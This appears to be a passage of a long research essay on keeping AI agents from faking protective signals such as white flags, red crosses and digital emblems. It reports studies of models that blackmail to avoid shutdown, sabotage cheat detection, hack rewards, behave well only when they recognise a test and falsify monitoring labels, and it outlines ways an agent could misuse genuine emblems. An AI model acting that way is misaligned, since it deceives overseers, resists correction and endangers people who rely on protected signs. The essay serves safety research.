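Setting the limit d to zero would formally forbid all false flags, but a policy that samples its actions usually keeps a small chance of every action that nobody has masked. The multiplier would keep rising, and violations would become rarer without quite stopping. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that Lagrangian methods can break the limit while the multiplier is still adapting and should not be mistaken for a hard safety filter.

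### How well the limits hold

Experiments with simulated robots and vehicles suggest that this warning is justified. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) reports that agents training on four driving tasks with the classic Lagrangian method broke their limits between 47 and 90 percent of the time, depending on the task. With an improved version of the method, they did so between 21 and 50 percent of the time.

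Training improves results, but they vary a lot between methods. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) tested seven methods on eight simulated tasks, each at three levels of difficulty. The classic Lagrangian method finished within the limit in 96 percent of cases but did not earn high rewards. The least reliable method did so in 25 percent of cases, and an ordinary learner that ignored the limit finished within it in 12 percent.

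These percentages refer to average violations, which can hide very bad episodes. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, give the example of a policy with no violations in 90 episodes and 100 in each of the other ten. Its average of 10 is well within a limit of 25, but one episode in ten has violations at four times the limit. When they trained agents with standard methods on three navigation tasks, the worst tenth of episodes averaged between 4.4 and 18.2 times the limit. Eight of the nine combinations of method and task in their table also broke the limit on average. On two walking and running tasks, however, several methods brought the worst episodes within the limit without losing much reward.

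The most detailed comparison comes from a military wargame. In *Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning*, Bagci, Yalcindag and colleagues (2026) trained programs to plan air strikes in five scenarios. A mission counted as a violation if it lost a crewed aircraft, left one short of fuel or sent one into closed airspace. The limit was violations in 5 percent of missions. They trained each method three times and tested it on 3,000 new missions, first using the program's most probable plan and then using plans drawn at random from its policy.

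| Method | Violations, most probable plan | Violations, randomly drawn plans | Worst rate in any scenario, most probable plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 1,325 | 1,286 | 100% |
| Lagrangian limit on the average | 12 | 174 | 5% |
| Same, with closed airspace masked | 203 | 237 | 76.5% |
| Mask on all plans that a learned model rates as risky | 16 | 19 | 2.5% |

The mask on closed airspace kept every mission planned with it out of that airspace. But it did nothing to stop the program from losing aircraft, which accounts for the extra violations in that row. In one training run, this method broke a rule in 3.9 percent of test missions overall but in 19.5 percent of those in one scenario.

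The broader mask in the last row kept the measured rate within 5 percent in every scenario, but it also made the program too cautious. In the two hardest scenarios, the program called off the strike in four of six cases, even though a safe and effective plan existed. A similar mask on truce flags might stop an agent from raising honest ones.

Hard overrides work better than penalties when developers can predict which actions are unsafe. *Learning When to Act* (Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on balancing tasks, such as keeping a pendulum upright. The override was a backup controller that took over whenever a short forecast showed the system leaving its safe range. With a Lagrangian penalty for breaking the same rule instead, violation rates were as high as 35 percent, even for the best saved version of the agent. The override's mathematical guarantee requires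 an accurate model of the machine. Developers can get one for a pendulum from physics, but they have no comparable model for predicting whether an enemy will mistake a stream of network traffic for a hospital's.

### What exactly is forbidden?

Kwik and Wiese suggest that a human give the cyber-defence agent that poses as the Red Cross further training on labelled examples, to limit which domains, signs and internet addresses it may imitate. The agent could still invent other defences. They admit this training is technically difficult, partly because such an agent has so many possible actions and observations.

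Training on examples makes imitation less likely but does not prevent it. A filter on the agent's tools would be firmer and would avoid some of the difficulty, because it only has to inspect each web page or address the agent is about to publish. It could block the fake Red Cross website in Kwik and Wiese's scenario while hindering few lawful decoys, since these rarely need to resemble the Red Cross. Hospitals are harder to list because there are many of them and their addresses change.

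The law does not supply a complete list either. Kwik and Wiese note that lawyers still debate whether a domain, an internet address or metadata counts as an "indicator". White, Kwik and Velenczei give the example of a program that identifies a network as a humanitarian organisation's from its traffic metadata, such as the timing and size of messages. A list of signs would not cover an agent that imitates that pattern, or one that sends noise the enemy's classifier labels "medical", because neither needs to copy a name or an emblem.

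A ban on all deception would cover these cases, but it would also forbid lawful decoy servers, which are often the reason for deploying the agent. White, Kwik and Velenczei's account of perfidy suggests a rule based on effect instead, under which the agent must not cause an enemy to hold back by making it falsely believe that a target is protected.

| Act | List of protected signs | Ban on all deception | Rule based on effect |
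|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the Red Cross website | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Imitating an aid agency's traffic | Missed | Forbidden | Forbidden, if developers can tell how the enemy will read it |
| Sending noise that a classifier reads as "medical" | Missed | Forbidden | Forbidden, on the same condition |
| Setting up a decoy server full of worthless files | Allowed | Forbidden | Allowed |
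| Making a military network look civilian, purely for defence | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden, though probably lawful |

The rule based on effect fits the purpose of the law best, but it is the hardest to turn into a mask. Developers rarely have the enemy's classifier. They could block anything that several of their own classifiers label as medical, but the enemy's might label other things as medical. The rule also forbids too much in the last row of the table, because an attacker who spares civilians will hold back from a network that merely looks civilian. White, Kwik and Velenczei avoid this by counting only deceptions that someone exploits to harm people. That condition would again allow a false red cross that hurts nobody, which the emblem rules forbid, so developers would still need the list of signs.

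### The nearest substitute

Gaps in a ban matter more with a trained agent than with most people, because training steers the agent towards whatever still earns a reward. Suppose a cyber-defence agent earns 5 points for copying the Red Cross website, 4.8 for imitating an aid agency's traffic, 4.5 for sending misleading noise and 1 for honest defence. If developers remove the option to copy the website, the agent loses only 0.2 points, because it can switch to imitating traffic. It will turn to honest defence only after developers have blocked all three tricks.

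Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, documented this kind of switching. They built 72 simulated sets of rules, 32 of them based on real regulations whose loopholes authorities had later closed. They removed those corrections and trained a language model to score well under the original rules, without asking it to look for loopholes. Whenever the model found one, their program added a ban on that strategy to the model's instructions. Any plan that broke a ban received no reward.

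The model rediscovered loopholes matching 61 percent of the real corrections. The researchers extended five of the simulations to 100 rounds, and the model kept finding loopholes throughout. Its later plans often scored lower, so the bans reduced what it could gain. But in the simulations of drug patents and credit cards, it kept the underlying trick and adjusted the plan to fit the wording of the bans. Making the penalties in the rules up to 20 times heavier delayed the first loophole but had little effect on how many the model eventually found.

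Language models simulated the institutions and judged whether a loophole matched a real one, so these figures are weak evidence of how easily real regulations would fail. Many of the automatically written bans also targeted a trick's visible form rather than what made it work, and skilled lawyers might have written better ones.

In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) found a similar shift in a coding model that had learned three ways to cheat faulty tests. When they blocked two of the ways and continued training, between 85 and 91 percent of the cheating used the third. Correct scoring worked much better, cutting cheating from 40 to 3 percent of answers, but the model did not lose the ability to cheat. When they brought back the faulty tests, it was cheating frequently again within 22 training steps, compared with 164 the first time.

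Developers could apply the lesson about scoring to protective signals. In a simulation, they can record why each attacker turned back, and if it mistook the target for a protected one, they could score the attack as though it had succeeded. The website, the traffic and the noise would then not improve the agent's score, and developers would not have to list them in advance. This works only for mistakes that the simulated attackers can make, so a trick that never improved the score in training could still fool a real enemy's classifier.

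### What clean tests can prove

Suppose an agent sends no false signals in n independent trials. If its true chance of doing so in each trial is p, the probability of a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p that makes this probability 5 percent:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

| Clean trials | Upper bound on the rate | False signals this allows in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
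| 59 | 5% | 50,000 |
| 200 | 1.5% | 15,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

The true rate may be far below the bound, or even zero, but the trials cannot show that. At the 10 percent tolerance threshold from the earlier example, receivers would accept 1,000 false white flags only if they also saw at least 9,000 honest ones.

The trials must also resemble the situations where the agent will work. If a false flag would help in only one trial in 100, then 3,000 trials include just 30 in which the agent has a reason to fake. An agent that fakes nearly 10 percent of the time in such situations could still get through all 30 without faking. Developers learn more by testing the agent mostly in battles it is losing.

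Similar trials provide less information than the same number of independent ones. Suppose developers run 100 trials on each of 30 simulated battlefields, and results on the same battlefield have a correlation of 0.5. A standard correction divides the 3,000 trials by 1 + 99 × 0.5, which leaves the equivalent of about 59 independent trials. The upper bound is then roughly 5 percent instead of 0.1 percent.

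The same correlation makes a fleet of identical agents more dangerous than its average rate of false signals suggests. If 1,000 drones each have a 0.1 percent chance of sending a false signal on any day and act independently, they send about one a day in total, and more than five on only about six days in 10,000. If they all run one policy and the same conditions trigger a false signal in every drone, there may be none for years and then 1,000 in a day. The long-run average is the same, but receivers who could tolerate one false signal a day may stop honouring the signal after 1,000 in a day.

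Training several policies separately may not solve this, because the same reward can lead them to the same trick. When Bagci and colleagues trained their strike planner three times without a limit, all three versions sent aircraft through closed airspace in every test mission of one scenario.

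## Can a language model be taught the reason for restraint?

A mask or filter covers only the signals its designers thought of. A sailor who understands why a false mayday is wrong needs no separate rule about rescue beacons, and a language model might be able to generalise in the same way. It would have to recognise that an unfamiliar signal depends on trust, as a white flag does, and then refrain from faking that signal even when doing so would help with its task. A model that can explain why nobody may fake a red cross can probably recognise such signals. It is much less certain that it would refrain from faking them, and the best evidence on this comes from experiments about blackmail and sabotage.

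### From giving advice to acting on it

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to stop older Claude models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas. In one, the model reads a company's emails and learns that the man about to shut it down is having an affair. It can blackmail him or accept the shutdown. In others, it can sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Researchers call such tests honeypots because they tempt the model to misbehave.

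The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved after different kinds of training. The amounts are in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

| Training examples | Amount of text | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, in which the model declines to misbehave | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, in which it also reasons about its values | About 30 million | About 3% |
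| More of the same, with reasoning | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma themselves | 3 million | About 1% |

Training on ten thousand examples of good behaviour had little effect by itself. Adding the reasons to the examples made a large difference, although the model behaved well in both sets. Kutasov and colleagues obtained the reasoning by instructing the model to be open, oppose deception and leave final decisions to humans, then removed those instructions before training. The two sets may therefore also have differed in caution and tone, so the reasons may not account for all of the improvement.

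The advice conversations were the most efficient. In one, a user might ask whether a power company should let its automatic defences cut off more of the network without human approval. The model only talked in these conversations, yet it behaved better later when it had to act. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. In the full method, Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, a long statement of how the model should behave and why. Without that step, the misconduct rate was 19 percent, so discussing ethics with users was not enough alone.

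Kutasov and colleagues also ran a broader automated audit with dilemmas less like the training examples. Training on test-like cases did not reduce misconduct in this audit, while the model trained on advice had the best overall score. They report a similar pattern in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model. It was trained on test-like dilemmas and almost never resorted to blackmail, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on such dilemmas.

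A developer could use the same method for protective signals. In the training conversations, a network administrator might ask whether to disguise military servers as Red Cross servers, and the model would explain who would suffer and suggest ordinary decoys. The developer would then test the model as an agent with a different signal, such as a distress beacon. If the model declined to misuse the beacon, that would be much better evidence that it understood the reason for restraint than if it refused again to imitate the Red Cross.

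### Documents, stories and a disagreement

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes a model that should be helpful while avoiding actions that are "unsafe, unethical, or deceptive". Anthropic is wary of narrow rules because a model trained to always recommend professional help, even when this does not serve the person, might learn that it is the kind of entity that cares most about covering itself. Similarly, a model trained only to avoid using the red cross emblem might refuse to help a real field hospital mark its tents.

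Kutasov and colleagues trained models on invented articles and discussions about the constitution, together with stories about AIs that behave well. With a large set of these, the blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 percent. The stories were not about blackmail, and many described ordinary difficult conversations.

Their explanation is that the earlier safety training had consisted almost entirely of chat. When the model became an agent in a dramatic situation, it treated the situation as the opening of a story and behaved as it predicted a fictional AI would. As evidence, they found that Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in one test when the AI in the scenario was not named Claude. If the explanation is right, training a model on stories in which AIs behave well would lead it to predict better behavior. The same problem could arise with truce flags, since a model's training data includes plenty of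 adventure stories that present a false surrender as a clever trick.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* is less encouraging. Midtraining is extra training on documents, done after the main pretraining and before the later stages that shape a model's behaviour. OpenAI found that training on documents about misaligned AIs made a model behave worse in situations similar to those in the documents, but this effect tended to disappear after the model was trained to reason. On more realistic chat and agent tests, models trained on aligned documents scored about the same as models trained on misaligned ones.

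These are early results from one model, and OpenAI used different documents, so they do not refute Anthropic's results. But they suggest that training an agent on essays about why the red cross matters might not change its behaviour. Opinions of this kind of training are mixed even within Anthropic. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey wrote this in December, seven months after Kutasov and colleagues reported their successes, and was describing more than one kind of training. Transfer from advice to blackmail can happen, but Lindsey's assessment is a good reason not to count on similar transfer for a different temptation.

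The training that follows the lesson also matters. Kutasov and colleagues found that the improvement survived further reinforcement learning, but they tested this on tasks that rewarded harmless behaviour. An agent in a war game might instead earn points for a false flag thousands of times after learning why it should not raise one. The researchers do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat where training encourages it.

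### When the reason seems not to apply

A model that understands the reason for a rule can also argue for an exception. A model that cares about soldiers who will later rely on white flags might still raise a false one if it expects to escape detection, just as a selfish agent might, because an undiscovered deception wouldn't harm those soldiers. It would probably underestimate the chance of discovery some of the time, and a clever opponent or user could encourage that mistake.

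A flat prohibition has no such gap, which is one advantage of the strict legal rule on the red cross. A model can be taught both the reason and the rule. The reason helps it recognise that a new signal is protected, and the rule forbids faking that signal whatever the odds of discovery. Kutasov and colleagues have the impression that teaching principles together with examples of good behaviour works best, though they did not test this combination of reason and rule.

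### How cheating spread to other misconduct

In November 2025, Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a study by MacDiarmid and colleagues of what else a model learns when it learns to cheat. The researchers gave a pretrained model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on real tasks from Anthropic's own training in which those cheats worked. One cheat made a program quit early with a code that counted as passing the tests.

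The model learned to cheat, as expected, but it also misbehaved in ways that nobody had rewarded. When the researchers asked it to help write software to detect such cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12 percent of the time. It also cooperated with malicious users and reasoned privately about hiding its aims. Safety training based on chat made it behave well in chat, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent.

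The researchers then changed the training instructions to tell the model that cheating on these tasks was acceptable, a method they call inoculation prompting. The model still cheated more than 99 percent of the time, but its other misconduct fell by 75 to 90 percent. They think the model has learned from human writing to associate cheating with other bad behaviour, so cheating against instructions makes it more like a character who would also commit sabotage, while cheating with permission does not.

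On this account, a model's understanding of an act can matter as much as the act itself. Rewarding false signals in training might therefore be dangerous even if the agent will never be used on a battlefield. A model rewarded for faking surrenders in a game, when it believes the rules forbid this, could become less honest in its office work.

### Allowing a bluff but not a false flag

Some agents have to deceive. A poker player who never bluffs loses money, and a military planner needs feints and camouflage. The inoculation result suggests that developers should tell the model explicitly when a task involves deception that the other side has accepted. Poker players agree to face bluffs, and armies accept that their enemies will hide. A model that is told this when it learns to bluff has less reason to conclude that it is dishonest in general.

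If a war game rewards false surrenders, developers would do better to score them as failures than to tell the model that they are allowed there. They could save that permission for lawful ruses. Permitting false surrenders might keep the habit from spreading to sabotage, but the model would still practise the trick thousands of times. It might then fake a surrender wherever it believed it was playing a game, and a command centre's screen can look very much like a game.

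The 2025 study did not test whether a model can distinguish feints from false claims to protection. Developers could test this by training three copies of a model in the same war game. One would be given no explanation of when deception is acceptable, another would be taught that all deception is allowed, and the third would be taught that feints are allowed but false claims to protection are not. All three would earn points only for feints. The developers would then move the copies to a new game in which a false distress call also earns points. If the third copy faked no fewer calls than the others, the explanation would not have helped.

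### Asking "what if everyone did it?" in words

Developers can build universalization into an agent's reward. With a language model, they can also use the instructions to ask what would happen if everyone acted the same way. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti et al., 2024) tested this in a simulation called GovSim. In one scenario, five language-model agents shared a lake, fished it every month and could discuss what to do.

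The lake held at most 100 tons of fish, and whatever remained after the month's fishing doubled, up to that limit. If the lake holds h tons and each of the five agents catches x, next month's stock is 2(h − 5x), so the stock shrinks if x is more than h/10. From a full lake, each agent can take 10 tons a month indefinitely. If each takes 15, 25 tons remain and grow to 50, and the same catch the next month would empty the lake.

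Most of the models overfished until the stock collapsed. Even the best model preserved the shared resource in fewer than 54 percent of runs. The researchers then added a sentence telling each agent that the stock would shrink if everyone caught more than a stated amount, and the agents preserved the resource for longer.

This sentence helped by drawing attention to what would happen if everyone behaved alike and by supplying the safe catch, which weak models may have been unable to work out. The models were from 2024, and today's would have little trouble with the arithmetic, but that ability does not make them restrained. In the promise-breaking experiments by Shi and colleagues, GPT-5.2 nearly always broke its word in the diner's dilemma, where everyone would have done better by ordering cheaper meals. Those experiments did not include a universalization prompt, so they don't show whether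 one would have helped.

For a truce flag, the reminder might read, "If every army in your position faked a surrender, nobody could surrender safely." Unlike the safe catch, this gives the agent no information that helps it win. An agent that overfishes soon runs out of fish itself, but an army that is about to win may never need a white flag again. The fishing result therefore shows that a reminder can help agents protect something they will need, which is easier than getting them to protect something that only strangers will need.

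### Language models in simulated wars

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) tested how language models choose targets. Drinkall ran 30 simulations with each of three models. In each simulation, a single model ran six fictional nations as they responded to a surprise attack over 14 turns. On each turn, a nation could choose up to three actions from a list of 30, from peace talks to air strikes.

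Five of the actions were clearly described as strikes on civilians. The hospital strike, for example, was described as ending emergency care for the area. At least one nation chose such a strike in two-thirds of the simulations with Llama 3.1, about a third of those with GPT-4o and a sixth of those with Gemini 2.5. These strikes were a small share of the models' actions. Llama chose 3.47 per simulation on average, out of as many as 252 actions. Strikes on civilians became more frequent later in the simulations.

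Half of the available actions were strikes of some kind, which Drinkall acknowledges may have encouraged aggression. The study had no human comparison group, and all three models are now old. The results still show that a model trained on the Geneva Conventions may choose to bomb a hospital when that is one of the listed options and nobody mentions the law.

These models failed to honour protection, but the study does not test whether they would commit perfidy by faking it, because the list of actions contained no false surrender, white flag or red cross. The closest option was a "unilateral ceasefire window", in which a nation paused its attacks to see whether the other side would do the same. A nation could choose this and order a strike on the same turn or the next. That would not always be perfidy, since an announced pause does not by itself oblige the enemy to stop fighting, but it would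 be a similar betrayal. Drinkall did not measure how often this happened, though anyone with the records of the 90 simulations could count the cases.

Drinkall also describes a 2025 study in which Mavi and colleagues gave models openly unlawful targeting orders and recorded whether they refused. This does not test whether a model would choose perfidy on its own either. A model may refuse an order to attack from under a white flag, because the order itself describes the crime, and still think of the same trick when ordered only to hold a bridge.

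A proper test could add a surrender action to Drinkall's simulation. Opponents would stop firing when a nation surrendered, the nation could still attack, and other nations would sometimes need to surrender honestly. The available actions would also include feints and decoys, so that a model could not pass by avoiding all deception. Researchers could then invent a sign, such as three green lamps that mark vehicles carrying the wounded, to test whether the model had learned the reason for restraint or only a list of forbidden acts. They would tell the model what the lamps meant and why armies respected them, but not that faking them was forbidden. If the model never raised a false white flag but hung green lamps on its tanks, it would have learned only the list.

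### Behaving well for the examiner

A model might pass such a test because it recognised that it was being tested. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, the researcher Neel Nanda describes how Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0 percent on Anthropic's tests for misconduct, but had also become much better at realising when it was being tested. In a follow-up described in Anthropic's report on Sonnet 4.5, researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with recognising tests, and the model then misbehaved more in some cases.

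Sonnet 4.5 had also trained on dilemmas resembling the tests. Its perfect score therefore has at least two possible explanations besides good character: the training had prepared it for the tests, and it recognised that it was being tested. These probably reinforce each other, since training on artificial dilemmas may teach a model to recognise them.

As a hypothetical example, suppose a model never fakes a signal when it suspects a test, but otherwise fakes one in 20 percent of the situations where faking would help. If it recognizes 95 percent of such tests, it will fake a signal in 1 percent of them. If it mistakes 10 percent of such real situations for tests, it will fake a signal in 18 percent of the real situations. Running more tests of the same kind would make the 1 percent estimate more precise but no closer to 18 percent.

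If Kutasov and colleagues are right that models slip into the role of a fictional AI, a model that takes a situation for a story may sometimes behave worse than it would if it thought the situation was real. The nations in Drinkall's simulation had names like Oceana and Eastland, and the models running them may have bombed hospitals partly because they took the war for a game. If so, the simulation could exaggerate the danger. But a military planning tool will also see maps, unit names and reports of distant events, and it may not be able to tell a real war from an exercise.

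Researchers have often detected such suspicions by reading a model's written reasoning, but Lindsey reports that this is becoming less reliable. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic's interpretability team is therefore working on ways to inspect a model's internal activity directly.

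Misconduct outside tests helps show how far good test scores can be trusted. Lindsey mentions that Claude and other AI systems have carried out cyberattacks on real people and systems, and have tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Anthropic has also described case studies in which models from several developers falsified labels used for AI monitoring. Such a label is much like a protected marker, because people who trust it look less carefully at what it is attached to.

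Developers could test an agent's use of protective signals by giving it the same temptation to misuse them in two settings. In one, the agent would take part in an obvious naval exercise. In the other, it would handle routine messages for a shipping company and discover that a false distress call would get a delayed vessel into port first. If the rate of misuse differed greatly between the two, that would suggest the agent's honesty depended on who seemed to be watching. The second setting would have to be convincing in every detail, including the radio link, but developers would also have to make sure that no call from it reached a real coastguard.

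## Can authentication take the place of restraint?

A developer who cannot be sure how an agent will behave outside a test might prefer a signal that the agent cannot fake. A digital signature could provide this, because only the holder of a secret key can produce a valid one, whereas anyone can paint a red cross. If armies honoured only signed markers, an agent's honesty would matter less. This could work for some signals, mainly markers for hospitals and other institutions that have time to register. It would not help someone who suddenly needs to surrender, because a signature shows only who vouched for a marker, and he has nobody to vouch for him.

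### How the digital emblem works

The ICRC wants a digital red cross for the computers of hospitals and aid organisations. The ICRC's *Modern Warfare; Timeless Emblems* explains that it chose a design called ADEM, the Authentic (or Authenticated) Digital Emblem, after nearly four years of consultations. Linker (2026), in *ADEM Core Specification*, sets out a draft of the format. For a hospital's server, it would work roughly like this:

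1. The hospital creates a private key, which it uses to sign, and a public key, which anyone can use to check its signatures.
2. An authority, such as a government or an aid organisation, signs an endorsement. This states that the public key belongs to the hospital and that the hospital may issue emblems. It can also limit which internet addresses the emblems may cover and how long each one lasts.
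3. The hospital signs an emblem that lists the protected domain names or addresses and the dates for which it is valid. Linker's example lasts 31 days.
4. An attacker's software fetches the emblem and endorsements. It checks the signatures and dates, and whether the listed addresses fall within the authority's limits.
5. The software compares the authority's key with the keys that its own side trusts.

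The check returns one of eight grades, from "unsigned" to "endorsed" by a trusted authority. Organisations must also record certificates for their main keys in public logs, so they cannot later deny having used those keys. In an earlier version, *An Authenticated Digital EMblem* (2023), Linker, Jackson and Basin also say that malware which breaks into a router must check again for emblems on the machines it can now reach.

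The attacker has to be able to look up and verify an emblem secretly. Fainchtein, Linker and colleagues (2026) point out in *Digital Emblems*, a draft list of requirements, that a hospital's owner could otherwise use the emblem as an intrusion alarm. An army would probably stop checking for emblems if doing so gave away its plans. ADEM can therefore deliver emblems through the domain name system (DNS), which computers consult when they look up a website's address. The attacker's lookup resembles an ordinary visitor's, although it is easier to notice if almost nobody visits the server. The attacker's software can then verify the signatures on the attacker's own machine.

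Secret checking also makes violations harder to prove. If an army destroys a marked hospital's records, the hospital may be able to show that the emblem was available at the time, but not that the attacker looked at it. Fainchtein and colleagues say that giving the hospital proof that the attacker looked would conflict with keeping checks undetectable.

### A prototype without a standard

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an open community that writes many of the internet's technical standards, approved a working group on digital emblems in May 2025. According to the IETF's *Digital Emblems (diem)* page, the group must produce requirements, an architecture and a protocol, in that order. It planned a last call for comments on the requirements for November 2025, but was still revising them in July 2026. That month, Jensen (2026) offered an individual proposal for the architecture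 in *DIEM Architecture Example*.

The initial standard will cover only assets with a domain name. The charter excludes QR codes, Bluetooth and other short-range methods, so the standard will not give an ambulance a signed marker that a passing drone could read.

The ICRC presented a prototype of a digital emblem in Geneva on 9 July 2026, but agents and armies do not use it yet. Swissinfo's *The Red Cross plans to extend its protection to cyberspace* reports that refining and testing it will take several years, and that states will have to write it into the law of war.

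The ICRC does not want a central body to approve each emblem. In *IHL's lighthouse navigating towards a digital emblem*, D'Cunha and Vignati (2026) argue that whoever is responsible for a hospital or medical unit must be able to decide in real time when to display it. The emblem must also be removable, because a marked hospital may attract attacks. These requirements are sensible in a war, but they leave each army to decide whose endorsements to believe. An enemy hospital's endorsement will often come from the enemy's own government, which has a motive to lie.

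### Would an agent spoof a signed emblem?

Kwik and Wiese think cyber-defence agents are "extremely unlikely" to spoof certificate-based signs such as ADEM. They are probably right about forgery. An agent that invents signatures at random will almost never produce a valid one, so training will rarely, if ever, have a successful forgery to reinforce.

But an agent may not need to forge an emblem. Linker's draft lets one emblem cover every address under a domain, such as all names ending in "clinic.example". An agent that can edit the domain's records can create the name "backup.clinic.example" and point it at a military server, which the genuine emblem then covers too. The draft forbids using a marked domain for unprotected services, but the signature check cannot detect the violation.

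*Oblivious Digital Tokens* (Liskij, Ding and colleagues, 2025) describes similar tricks. A dishonest administrator can give an unprotected computer the address of a protected one, or route the unprotected computer's traffic through the protected one so that both look like the same machine. Ermert's *DIEM* reports that at an IETF meeting before the group was approved, Daniel Kahn Gillmor of the American Civil Liberties Union asked whether an emblem on an encrypted connection would protect the domain, the data or the computer. An agent could exploit any disagreement about the answer.

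These tricks require access to something that is actually protected. A military agent could well have that access, because military medical services are allowed to use the emblem and may share a network with other units. Changing addresses and rerouting traffic are also ordinary tools of cyber defence, so an agent might try them for other reasons and discover that attacks become less frequent.

The draft also permits unsigned emblems, which an agent could publish without a key. These rank lowest, but any result other than "invalid" still marks an asset as protected. An agent could also go back to a fake Red Cross website or imitate an aid agency's traffic, and either would still work on attackers who did not insist on a signature.

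Kwik and Wiese mention that a NATO centre has tested ADEM in an exercise, but they report no experiment in which a learning agent tried to abuse it. Their claim is therefore plausible for forged signatures but doubtful for the misuse of genuine ones. Developers could reduce this misuse by denying the agent access to signing keys, the records of marked domains and routes through medical machines. These restrictions are much easier to define than a ban on looking like a hospital.

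Liskij and colleagues propose a stronger link between emblem and machine. In their design, a protected computer's processor has a sealed part that the administrator cannot alter. The attacker plants a small program on the computer, and the program opens an ordinary encrypted connection to the attacker's server. The sealed part adds a signed token that depends on the program's memory. If the token matches what the attacker expects, the program and the emblem are on the same machine. The sealed part adds a token to every such connection, so it cannot distinguish checks from other connections.

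In their prototype, each token took about 144 milliseconds to generate. The larger drawback is that an attacker must break into a hospital's computer to learn that the hospital is protected. Other researchers have extracted secret keys from sealed processors of this kind, and anyone with such a key could copy the emblem to another machine.

### What a valid signature leaves open

In White, Kwik and Velenczei's scenario, a convoy releases armed drones even though its digital signatures match a registry of protected vehicles. A signature could prove that a health ministry vouched for an ambulance in the morning, but not that nobody loaded weapons into it at noon.

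| Problem | Does checking the signature detect it? | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger invents an emblem | Yes | Rejecting unsigned emblems |
| A thief uses the hospital's key | Not until the hospital notices | Short-lived emblems, revocation |
| A government endorses a barracks as a clinic | No | Endorsement by a neutral organisation |
| A real hospital shelters a military server | No | Inspection, penalties |

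Limits on endorsements reduce the damage from stolen keys. If the authority has restricted a hospital's key to 16 addresses, a thief cannot use it to protect a whole army. Revocation is slower because Linker recommends checking keys against lists downloaded beforehand. An attacker using last week's list will still accept a key stolen yesterday.

The original paper, *ADEM* (2023), aims for accountability as well as authentication, and accountability may be the more useful property. A sender has far more to lose by faking an emblem when receivers can identify the sender, and a signed emblem identifies its issuer. If an army discovers a barracks behind a clinic's emblem, it can stop trusting the government that endorsed the emblem and still trust other endorsers. Authentication therefore gives a self-interested agent a reason for restraint, provided that its training includes this loss of trust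 as a consequence of faking.

Without later checks, misuse of a signed emblem might go unnoticed as easily as misuse of an unsigned one. *A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem* (2023), which proposes markers that drones could read, points out that a drone may spare a target without its operators learning that an emblem was the reason. Even if they do learn, they may be unable to tell whether the emblem was justified. Armies could have drones record each emblem they honour and examine a sample of the sites later.

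### Which signature scheme?

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that their unreleased models had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies say the weaknesses do not immediately threaten the public and do not affect the post-quantum standards published by NIST, the American standards institute. Those standards use different mathematics designed to resist quantum computers, and both companies plan to move their own systems to them by mid-2027. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the companies will not publish their methods.

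The example in Linker's draft uses ES512, an older signature scheme based on elliptic curves. The companies have not named the affected algorithms, so outsiders can't tell whether ES512 is among them. The standard is still years from use, so there is little reason to take the risk. Linker's format already requires the algorithm to be specified with each key, so it could be changed without redesigning the emblem.

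The label "post-quantum" doesn't guarantee that a signature scheme is secure, so the finished NIST standards are the safer choice. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how researchers using Claude Mythos Preview significantly weakened HAWK, a newer signature scheme also built to resist quantum computers.

The size of post-quantum signatures is a practical drawback for the emblem. An ES512 signature takes 132 bytes, while one from the middle version of ML-DSA, a NIST standard, takes 3,309. Operators often keep DNS answers below about 1,232 bytes so that each fits in a single packet. An emblem needs one signature for itself and another for every endorsement. The working group may have to deliver the signatures some other way, and an unusual download would make the attacker's check easier to notice.

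### People who cannot register first

A hospital can apply for an endorsement months before anyone attacks it. A soldier may decide to surrender in seconds, often against his commanders' wishes, so his own government is unlikely to vouch for him. An army could issue every soldier a key in advance, but soldiers planning an ambush would have keys too, so a valid signature would prove only that the sender belonged to that army.

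Authentication only partly helps with distress calls. A registered beacon can identify a ship, which helps rescuers find it and prosecutors trace a hoaxer, but it cannot show that the ship is sinking. A coastguard also could not ignore unregistered callers, since a passenger with a borrowed radio may be the only person left to call. *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* lists white flags, distress signals and emergency beacons among the messages that a digital protocol called Whiteflag could carry. Such a system could spread a genuine call faster, but rescuers would still have to respond to people who lack the equipment.

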